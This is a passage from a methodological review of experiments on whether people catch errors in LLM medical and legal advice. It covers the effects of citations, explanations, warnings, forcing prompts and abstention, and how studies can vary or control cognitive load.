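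Even with a transcript, it can be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. Two participants given the scenario of a bleed around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The LLM told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency by the LLM, though the omitted detail may have played a role. Either way, the participant told to lie down saw only one answer and could not tell from it that a slightly different message might have produced the opposite advice.

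Other mistakes were easy to catch without medical training. For example, one LLM gave a British participant an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some people redirected the conversation after an error. One deliberately withheld a symptom, then used it to test the LLM's suggestions. Two others seem to have been swayed by human qualities they saw in the LLM, such as its apparent confidence.

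A small study suggests that lay people leave out facts in legal questions too. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students from other subjects read the facts of a Chinese civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the others included 68.1% in messages that were nearly as long. The law students may have grouped the facts into familiar units, or they may have known which facts matter. The study didn't vary load, so it can't separate these explanations.

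Bean and colleagues didn't vary load either, and they report no measure of it. A heavier load could plausibly make people both forget to mention a symptom to the LLM and overlook the right suggestion in its reply. More wrong decisions under load would therefore not prove that people had become worse at detecting errors. The participants also had no pain and no sick child to look after, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

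Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they had done no better than that group. LLMs can't replace lay readers in such research. When the researchers had another LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its scores on the individual scenarios didn't predict people's scores.

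### Recognising the author and recognising an error

Schneiders and colleagues had three UK lawyers and ChatGPT answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each participant read nine answers from the lawyers and nine from the LLM, and rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 9, that they would feel confident acting on each:

| Experiment | Participants | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice |
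|---|---|---|---|
| First, source unknown | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source known | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source unknown | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were significantly more willing to act on the LLM's, but the difference was not significant when they knew. The preference was small, at half a point or less. Participants were fairly confident about acting on one-paragraph advice, whoever had written it.

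In a third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or an LLM had written each answer. Schneiders and colleagues scored these ratings with the area under the ROC curve, a measure from signal detection theory. It is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen lawyer-written answer as more likely to be a lawyer's than a randomly chosen LLM answer. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.59, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3. Shekar's participants did even worse on medical answers, identifying the author correctly in 50% to 53% of cases while rating their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5.

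These results measure how well people recognise who wrote an answer, which is a different skill from detecting errors. Suppose someone reads ten answers by a lawyer, one of them faulty, and ten by an LLM, two of them faulty. If she identifies every author and rejects everything the LLM wrote, she catches two of the three errors but also rejects eight of the 17 sound answers. Her d′ for authors is as high as it can be, but her d′ for errors is only about 0.5, and it would be zero if the lawyer had also made two errors. Conversely, a housing solicitor might see at once that 30 days is wrong in the deposit answer without knowing who wrote it.

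In one of the traffic questions, a person asked about a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The LLM repeated that name and based its advice on it. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader may well guess from the style that an LLM wrote the first answer, but not notice that it took the name of the law from the question.

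Being told who wrote an answer can still change how people react to it. In Shekar's third experiment, people trusted high-accuracy LLM answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor, but the label made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy answers. A significant effect for one set of answers and not the other doesn't prove that the label's effect differed between them. If it did differ, perhaps readers sensed that something was missing from the low-accuracy answers.

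Schneiders and colleagues wanted to know whether people would act on the advice, so they did not assess whether any of it was correct. Their participants' preference for the LLM therefore can't count as overreliance, because the preference did no harm if the LLM's answers were as good as the lawyers'.

The lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words to the LLM's 124, but the LLM's were harder to read according to Lix, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and longer words. The LLM's answers scored 72 and the lawyers' 57, where anything around 60 counts as very difficult. Nobody measured which answers placed the heavier mental load on participants. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, which would be the reverse of the idea that people trust text more when it is easy to read. Testing this would require answers matched for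 length and difficulty.

Participants can't have checked the answers much. The median time in the first experiment was just under 15 minutes for 18 cases, or at most 50 seconds per case. At 240 words a minute, a 50-word question takes 12 seconds to read and the average answer takes 37. The ratings are therefore first impressions. A tenant deciding whether to write to her landlord might take longer to judge an answer.

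### Advice that is known to be wrong

In experiments on general knowledge and reasoning, researchers have shown people advice that was certainly false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each. The LLM argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much the LLM still influenced participants.

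When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently right LLM 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong LLM persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, so four false arguments in a row had not made people more wary. The 48% is not a rate of missed errors, because even an LLM with a bad record could argue for the correct answer in the last conversation.

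The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than chance, and the experimenters told participants not to look anything up. This resembles the tenant's task if she never opens the government's page. She rarely gets feedback either. If she waits until day 30 and the landlord then pays, she will conclude that the LLM was right.

True arguments persuaded people more than false ones only when participants were very confident in their first answer. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking were best at resisting persuasion. This fits the under-investment account, but people can resist persuasion without detecting errors, since stubborn people also resist true advice. Jones and colleagues didn't vary or measure load.

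Advice from a company's or hospital's own chatbot raises a further problem, because people have reason to think the organisation stands behind it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website, but a customer who has just received an answer has little reason to look for another.

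In their review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They found that nearly all researchers measure reliance, but few measure scepticism or verification directly. Studies of organisations' own systems are rare. Some experiments in the review use wrong answers in neighbouring fields. For example, Kim and colleagues showed incorrect medical answers to people using a search engine with a built-in LLM, and varied how it expressed uncertainty. Bo and colleagues used problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which require reasoning rather than knowledge of the law.

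### What the studies of lay people varied and measured

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the answers contain known errors? | Did they measure load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues (medicine) | Author and accuracy of the answer; in one experiment, its label | Partly: physicians had graded accuracy, but "low" included doubtful answers | No, only how well people felt they understood |
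| Bean and colleagues (medicine) | One of three LLMs, or a source of the person's choice | The LLMs' own mistakes, none of them planted | No |
| *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (medicine) | Which of three LLMs wrote the answer | Physicians flagged them; lay people weren't asked to | No, only ease of understanding |
| Schneiders and colleagues (law) | Author of the advice, and whether people knew who it was | Unknown: nobody assessed accuracy | No |
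| Jones and colleagues (general reasoning) | The LLM's record of being right, feedback, and the kind of adviser | Yes | No |

None of the studies in the table varied load, so they can't show whether a heavier load makes lay people miss more errors. The high trust ratings also don't show that people were lazy. Without a measure of effort, we can't tell whether Shekar's participants skimmed the answers or thought hard but lacked the knowledge to reject them.

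The figures also don't allow a comparison with professionals, because the tasks were different. Biro's doctors were editing messages that contained definite mistakes, and they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Shekar's participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, but physicians had sometimes only doubted those answers. For law, there isn't even a rough figure. Schneiders and colleagues showed that people are willing to act on an LLM's legal advice, but the 18 answers haven't been checked against the law, so we don't know how many participants would have been wrong to do so.

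## Do explanations, citations and warnings help people catch errors?

Designers have tried to help people judge an LLM's answers by attaching sources, explaining the reasoning, warning that an answer may be wrong, making people think before they accept it, or having the LLM decline to answer. Any of these aids could make an answer easier to check. A link to the 10-day rule would let the tenant find the mistake in seconds. But a link can also make checking seem less necessary, because the answer looks as if someone has already checked it. If the tenant saw that the link led to a government page but didn't open it, she might become more confident that her landlord has 30 days.

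None of the experiments below set out to vary mental load, and few of them measured it.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses an LLM to write an answer that cites the passages found. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw the LLM's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

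The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the LLM was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, but they would then have caught none of its errors.

How the physicians treated the LLM's answer depended on whether they thought that a source supported it. When they and the LLM disagreed and one of them was right, they gave the right final answer this often:

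| First answer and advice | At least one passage seemed to support the LLM | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

(The rows correspond to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

The second row is the worrying one, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. Up to three physicians answered the same question, so a few misleading questions could account for many of the 15 correct first answers that physicians abandoned.

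Chanda and colleagues also observed perceived support rather than assigning it at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely to see support for the LLM's answer, and her doubt would then explain both why she rated the support as she did and why she switched. Nobody saw the LLM's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show that physicians would have resisted the wrong answers better without them.

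However, a source could mislead people if it is about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the claim. The tenant, for example, could take the "30 days" on the government's page as support for the wrong answer. The physicians didn't have to search for the relevant text, because the researchers highlighted it and excluded questions with more than five cited passages. They still had to decide whether the passage proved the answer, and a link doesn't make that easier.

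### Sources that people can open

An experiment that did vary the presence of sources found a more encouraging result. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional LLM answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither:

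| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns are rough calculations that treat the whole group as one reader and count disagreement with an answer as calling it faulty. Sensitivity is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the LLM's wrong answers looked more plausible than its right ones.

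Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although people still did little better than guessing. When answers came with both explanations and sources, people accepted almost as many wrong ones as when answers came with neither.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When people did click, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When the LLM was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time after clicking and 24.2% of the time when they had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful or more suspicious to begin with, so the links don't necessarily explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues also paid everyone the same $3.75, so participants had little reason to spend the extra minute and less to gain from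 it than a tenant with £900 at stake.

The links in this experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, so someone who opened one after reading a wrong answer had a good chance of finding a contradiction. The physicians who gave up right answers had read passages they thought agreed with the LLM. The two results are compatible if sources help when they expose the error and people read enough to notice it.

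Three of the fictional LLM's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that exposed the error. In the Brazil question, for example, the LLM answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. So contradictions helped people catch errors, but participants still accepted most of these answers. The three questions with contradictions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

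### Convincing explanations

Some kinds of explanation may expose errors better than others. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates an LLM's answers to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve themselves, just as the deposit question is too hard for a tenant who can't look up the rule.

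The researchers measured "false trust", the share of the answers a person accepts that are actually wrong. There were 25 people in each condition:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The LLM's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
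| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts increase false trust. But they measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing an argument for the answer led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, which lowered the share. The percentage of wrong answers that people accepted is a more useful figure for judging how many errors get through.

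Arguments for and against also gave the best result on that figure. But each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements, and the main results have no significance tests. The full reasoning text produced the same overall accuracy (60.4%), because people who read it accepted more right answers.

Participants weren't good judges of which explanation helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. An argument against the deposit answer might point out that different duties have different time limits, which would give the tenant a reason to look up the one that applies to her. If the LLM produced only a weak objection, she might feel that she had heard both sides and not look it up.

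Experts may get more from an explanation because they can compare it with what they know. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without an LLM, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. A list of possible diagnoses helped less than either. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice, but the gain in overall accuracy doesn't show how many the radiologists caught.

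### A score for verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score called balanced verifiability (v_bal), which doesn't reward a reader for agreeing with an LLM that is usually right. It requires two judgements of each answer, the first without the explanation and the second with it. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was correct. The score is the share of second judgements that are correct in each group, averaged across the four groups.

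Here is an invented example in which a pharmacist judges 100 answers, 20 of them wrong:

| Answer | Her judgement without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Right | Incorrect | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 10 | 1 (10%) |

v_bal = (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.575

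The explanations raise the pharmacist's overall accuracy from 70% to 78%, but she now catches only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 10. Her score of 0.575 reflects this, since it is not much better than the 0.5 she would get by ignoring the explanations and keeping her first judgements. Accepting every answer would also score 0.5, because she would be right about all the answers in the first two groups and none in the others. A drawback of the score is that every group has the same weight, so a few judgements in a small group can change it a lot.

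Nineteen students judged whether answers to competition maths problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. This difference is too small to show that explanations reduced accuracy, but it gives no sign that they helped.

Zhu and colleagues used LLMs as the readers in their other tests. Rewriting the explanations in simpler language, in numbered steps, in a more professional style or to sound less certain didn't consistently raise the score. For factual questions, having a stronger LLM check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

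LLMs don't get tired or lose track as people do, so these tests can't show whether simpler wording would help a patient under a heavy load. The tests also left out medical and legal advice. But the fact-check's advantage would apply to people too, because it adds information the explanation lacked. A note with the correct limit beside the second sentence of the deposit answer would show the tenant the mistake at once.

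### Warnings about the LLM and about the case

A warning can apply to an LLM in general or to one particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that used both kinds. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to work on six written cases with or without the warnings. Such training hadn't protected doctors from planted errors in the team's first trial. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of the six containing serious planted errors.

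The doctors in the warning group were told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. With each case they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average assessment of three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings probably helped, but the benefit could range from barely noticeable to large.

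Every doctor in the warning group received both the benchmark figure and the colour rating for each case, so the trial can't show which one worked. Their effects should differ, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can only make a doctor more or less suspicious in general, while the colour can help her identify which recommendation to doubt. Separating the effects would have required two more groups, one given only the benchmark figure and one given only the colour rating. The two parts might also depend on each other, since a doctor may need to know how accurate ChatGPT usually is to interpret the rating for one case.

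The 7.6-point figure is also a single average, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more wrong recommendations, made better use of sound ones, or both. For example, a reassuring colour might have led a doctor to accept a sound recommendation she would otherwise have doubted.

A traffic light takes little effort to use because other LLMs have already checked the answer, but it is only as reliable as their check. If all three had learned the same outdated rule about deposits, they might give the incorrect answer of 30 days a green light, and the tenant would have even less reason to open the government's page. Experiments with planted errors may overstate how well the signal works in practice, because LLMs might recognise mistakes that researchers insert more easily than mistakes that LLMs tend to make.

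### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can continue. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested several in 2021, including one in which people had to make their own decision before seeing an AI system's advice. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. The designs also made people accept fewer correct suggestions.

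People can still give up a right answer when they decide before seeing an AI system's suggestion. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had been right at first gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the suggestion confirmed their right answer, they gave it up in 62 of 1,193 cases (5%), which suggests roughly how often people change their minds for other reasons. When the suggestion was right and their first answer was wrong, they corrected it in only 200 of 481 cases (42%), so they weren't simply following the system. Everyone decided first, so these figures can't show how people would have answered if they had seen the suggestion from the start.

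After that, each participant saw one of six aids, such as the system's confidence or questions that prompted reflection on its suggestion. Showing the confidence significantly improved accuracy, but asking the questions didn't. With 18 people for each aid, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions may have overloaded people, because this aid had the highest "information load" of the six. But that load comes from a formula, not participants' ratings, so it can't show that anybody felt overloaded.

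Ghosh and colleagues did collect load ratings. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before accepting a draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no prompt. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without raising participants' load ratings. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful, another case in which people's impressions of an aid didn't match its effect.

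The flat ratings are good news for designers, but it is unclear why the prompt worked. People may have tried harder without the ratings detecting it, or the prompt may have helped them direct the same effort better.

For medical and legal answers, what the prompt asks people to do is likely to matter. If the tenant has to guess the time limit before reading the answer, she may guess 14 days and then accept the LLM's 30. If she has to name an assumption the answer makes, she might notice that it uses the same time limit for protecting a deposit and for returning it. She would then know what to look up, though she would still have to check it herself.

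### Answers that the LLM withholds

An LLM can also abstain, or decline to answer, on some questions. If it abstains when it is likely to be wrong, readers have fewer errors to catch. But abstention may also change how readers treat the answers they do get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, examined this with 455 adults who made eight decisions about personal finance. One group had an AI system that always gave advice. The other group's system showed the message "No advice available" for two of the decisions, and the researchers had told this group that it would give advice only when that was likely to be useful. In fact, they chose the two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

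| Participants' view of their own financial skill | System that always advised | System that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the small fall among participants with lower self-rated skill wasn't significant by itself. Participants rated their own skill, so the result may not apply to doctors and lawyers.

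After the last decision, participants answered three questions about how mentally demanding the tasks had been. Abstention appeared to lower these ratings among people who considered themselves skilled, and Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower demand made them more open to advice. That is possible, because every recommendation that conflicts with a person's own judgement takes effort to resolve. But the researchers didn't vary mental demand separately from abstention, and they measured it after people had accepted or rejected the advice. Also, in the two cases where the abstaining system made no recommendation, the other group's system recommended an equally good alternative, even if the person had already chosen well. Confident people in that group may have become less receptive because the system kept contradicting them for no clear benefit.

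The experiment did not test error detection, because all the advice was sound. Greater acceptance could be harmful if some of the advice were wrong. Suppose an LLM gives a pharmacist 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and she catches half of the errors, so five get through. If the LLM instead withholds 20 answers, including six of the wrong ones, four errors remain. Even if she trusts the remaining answers more and catches just one error in four, three get through. But if the LLM is no better than chance at choosing which 20 to withhold, about eight errors remain, and about six get through if she again catches one in four.

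## How can an experiment vary load or keep it from distorting its result?

To test whether a heavier load makes people miss errors in LLM answers, researchers have to raise the load and change as little else as possible. If they are testing whether a citation or a warning helps, they have to keep differences in load separate from the aid's effect. Both are difficult because a time limit makes a task more demanding but also stops the tenant from opening the government's page, and a list of sources gives her more to read.

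### Ways of raising load

Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, tried four methods of varying load on the same 120 people, who did multiplications, solved visual puzzles and made choices about money. In the baseline condition, participants had 21 seconds for each task. Three other conditions kept this time limit but added an extra job: remembering an eight-digit number, remembering a pattern of dots in a four-by-four grid, or listening to a letter every three seconds and clicking when it matched the letter three places earlier. In the remaining condition, participants had no extra job but were given only three seconds to choose an option or five to type an answer.

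The number and the letters lowered scores on the multiplications and puzzles by similar amounts. The dots had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. The time limit had the largest effect, but it also made people much worse at puzzles that were meant to be trivial. A study of LLM answers could include a similar control, such as an answer that recommends 500 tablets a day. If people under a time limit miss that error too, they probably haven't read the answer, and their other misses are weak evidence about their judgement.

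Bago and his colleagues combined a dot pattern with a seven-second limit in their experiment on judging headlines. Since the dots had only a weak effect, the time limit may have caused most of the effect in that experiment, although judging headlines is a different task.

People who were strongly affected by one method of adding load were also strongly affected by the others, so the methods seem to have something in common. Performance fell the most under load among those who did best on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers. This makes sense if people who rarely think an answer through do little checking for load to disrupt. A small average effect could therefore hide a large one among careful readers.

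| Method | What else it may change | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Memory task | How people divide their effort between two tasks | Recall scores, and performance on a standard task |
| Time limit | Whether people finish reading or look anything up | Reading times, and answers with an obvious error |
| Interruption | Whether people return to a check they had begun | Time taken to resume, and whether they reopen the source |
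| Case complexity | Length, the number of possible errors and the knowledge needed | Ratings and accuracy of people who get the case without advice |
| Demanding conversation beforehand | Tiredness, mood and time spent with the chatbot | Ratings, response times and recall of the conversation |

Payment for a memory task can affect results as much as the mental capacity the task uses up. Deck and colleagues offered $35 for recalling the number and $17 for a correct multiplication. This gave people a reason to remember the number but also to neglect the multiplication, so some of the lost accuracy may have been a choice. Recall scores give only a minimum estimate of load, because a person can try hard and still forget. When people take part at home, the scores can also overstate load, since a participant who writes the number down will recall it perfectly without any load. Remembering digits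 is also a poor choice of memory task for the deposit answer, because someone rehearsing them may confuse them with 10 and 30 days.

Time pressure and payment pressure can have different effects. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a time limit made people worse at using AI advice appropriately, which the researchers attribute to rushing. Under payment pressure, participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the advice. An experimenter who describes both as "pressure" would combine a treatment that cuts thinking time with one that seems to increase effort.

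A time limit can also be too mild. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the limit had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.19). Without load ratings, nobody can tell whether the experts hardly noticed it or worked harder to compensate.

Interruptions should reach everyone at the same point, for example after the third sentence of an answer. The prescribing experiment interrupted only people who were already checking. Researchers can run a pilot test without advice to see whether the complex cases are harder than the simple ones. In the prescribing experiment, they were hardly any harder.

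### A demanding conversation before a decision

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, researchers varied load by randomly assigning people to a simple or a complex conversation with a chatbot. They analysed data from 1,648 participants. In the simple version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions about subjects such as music. In the complex version, it described artists in terms of one another. For example, the third gave as many shows as the second and earned half as much as the first. Participants then had to remember the fourth artist's details while they made an unrelated decision. Without that instruction, the load might have faded before the decision began.

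Besides the higher ratings of mental demand and effort, two other results suggest that the manipulation worked. Ratings of physical demand hardly changed, though they would have risen too if participants had simply rated everything higher. Participants also took longer to respond after the complex conversation.

There is strong evidence that the conversation raised load, but only weak evidence that load changed people's decisions. The researchers conclude that load strengthened framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes people's choices, in two of three problems. It made no difference in three problems about people's preference for the status quo. But some of the published figures are inconsistent. For one framing problem, the 95% confidence interval after a simple conversation is 0.02 to 0.43, which excludes zero, yet the p-value is 0.388. An interval that matched the p-value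 would be about twice as wide. If the participants in the framing study were spread evenly over its twelve groups, there were about 46 in each, and the differences between the simple and complex conditions have p-values of roughly 0.08 and 0.25.

Excluding people after random assignment can also distort the result. In the study of status quo bias, the researchers dropped 40 participants who couldn't recall the scenario. If a heavy load makes more people fail such a check, dropping them removes the people it affected most. It is safer to screen participants before assigning them to a group, and then analyse everyone who was assigned.

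The method would transfer easily to LLM answers. A participant could use the chatbot to compare concerts and then judge the deposit answer. The two topics should be unrelated, as they were in this experiment, so that the conversation gives no hints about the answer.

### Keeping load the same

The simplest way to make two answers equally demanding is to have them differ in a single fact. The deposit answer becomes correct if its second sentence gives 10 days instead of 30. Both versions have the same length, the same score on any readability formula and the same number of claims to check. Researchers can show each version to half of the participants and compare hits with false alarms on nearly the same text.

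The medicines answer needs a new fourth sentence:

> Even a week of clarithromycin can cause this problem, so do not take both without asking your prescriber.

The corrected sentence has 18 words, like the false one it replaces, but it warns the patient instead of reassuring him. If every faulty answer in an experiment were reassuring and every sound one were a warning, participants could get a perfect score by rejecting every reassuring answer and accepting every warning. Some pairs therefore need a faulty answer that gives a false warning.

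When only certain items contain errors, an experiment can confuse the effect of the errors with the difficulty of the items. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, only three particular tasks contained errors, and participants judged those tasks more accurately than the others. The errors may have been easy to spot, or the tasks may have been easy in other ways. The researchers could have separated these explanations by preparing each task in two versions, one with an error and one without.

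Answer length is harder to isolate. Friedman and colleagues used LLM-written answers of 42 to 150 words and sorted them into short, medium and long only after they were written. Longer answers took longer to read, so the result could reflect the amount of information, the reading time or tiredness. The team recommends preparing versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information. The longest version would still have to contain padding, so researchers should also count the checkable claims in each version (about five in the deposit answer).

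The errors in that study could also be spotted from an inconsistency, because the researchers had changed only the conclusion. One participant wrote that the reasoning seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". A faulty answer meant to test people's knowledge should be consistent throughout.

A group that gets no aid has less to read, so its load differs from that of the other groups. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about LLMs that had the same narrator and differed in only one section. But a fourth group watched no video and finished in a median of 6.5 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the others. In a test of explanations, researchers could give the comparison group a neutral passage of the same length, such as a description of how landlords can transfer money. Whether they should depends on what they want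 to know. A hospital deciding whether to add explanations, for example, needs to know their overall effect, including the effect of the extra reading.

The order of the answers matters because people change during a session. Participants in the experiment by Deck and colleagues got somewhat better at multiplications and puzzles as they went on. Readers of LLM answers might improve with practice, get tired or come to trust the LLM. Researchers can't prevent all of these changes, but they can rotate the order so that each answer appears equally often near the start and near the end. A short session also helps. Friedman and colleagues cut a 40-question test to 15 questions to limit the burden on participants.

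Researchers need to decide in advance whether participants can consult references. The experiment measures what participants know and notice, and if they can look things up, it also measures whether they do and what they find. People taking part at home may use other sources even when told not to; the chatbot researchers had to exclude 63 people for using outside tools. Providing a fixed set of pages gives everyone the same opportunity to check, and a log can record which pages each person opens.

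Expertise can change both the load and its effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. When the system wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group's 30 readings came from only a few people, so the size of the differences is uncertain. Still, researchers who recruit people with different levels of expertise should randomise separately within each level, or one condition may end up with more experts than the other.

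### How many answers should be wrong, and when?

The share of faulty answers changes how suspicious a sensible reader should be. Suppose that her sensitivity is 1.37, as in the earlier example, that she knows the share p of faulty answers, and that she wants to make as many correct judgements as possible. Her best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

If half of the answers are faulty, c is 0 and she catches 75% of the errors. If one in ten is faulty, c is 1.60 and she catches only 18%, although she is just as good at telling faulty answers from sound ones. The formula weights a missed error and a false alarm equally. When a miss could harm a patient, a doctor should reject more answers than the formula implies, but she still has less reason to reject an answer when errors are rarer.

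Test sets often contain a much higher share of problem cases than people see at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, to study the effect of a high share. In a Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists using the standard procedure found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. Testing people with so few positive cases would be impractical. Even if one LLM answer in 20 were faulty, a participant would have to read 160 answers to see eight errors.

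The order of right and wrong advice also affects suspicion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists ten correct suggestions before a set of 40 in which 12 were wrong. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right in only about 3% of cases (0.7¹⁰), so the radiologists had good reason after the first set to think the system was more accurate than it would be in the second.

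This resembles how people come to rely on an LLM at work, if they try it on a few questions and like the answers. But because every radiologist began with the ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the misses that followed. To find out, researchers could give half of the participants wrong suggestions from the start, keeping the overall error rate the same.

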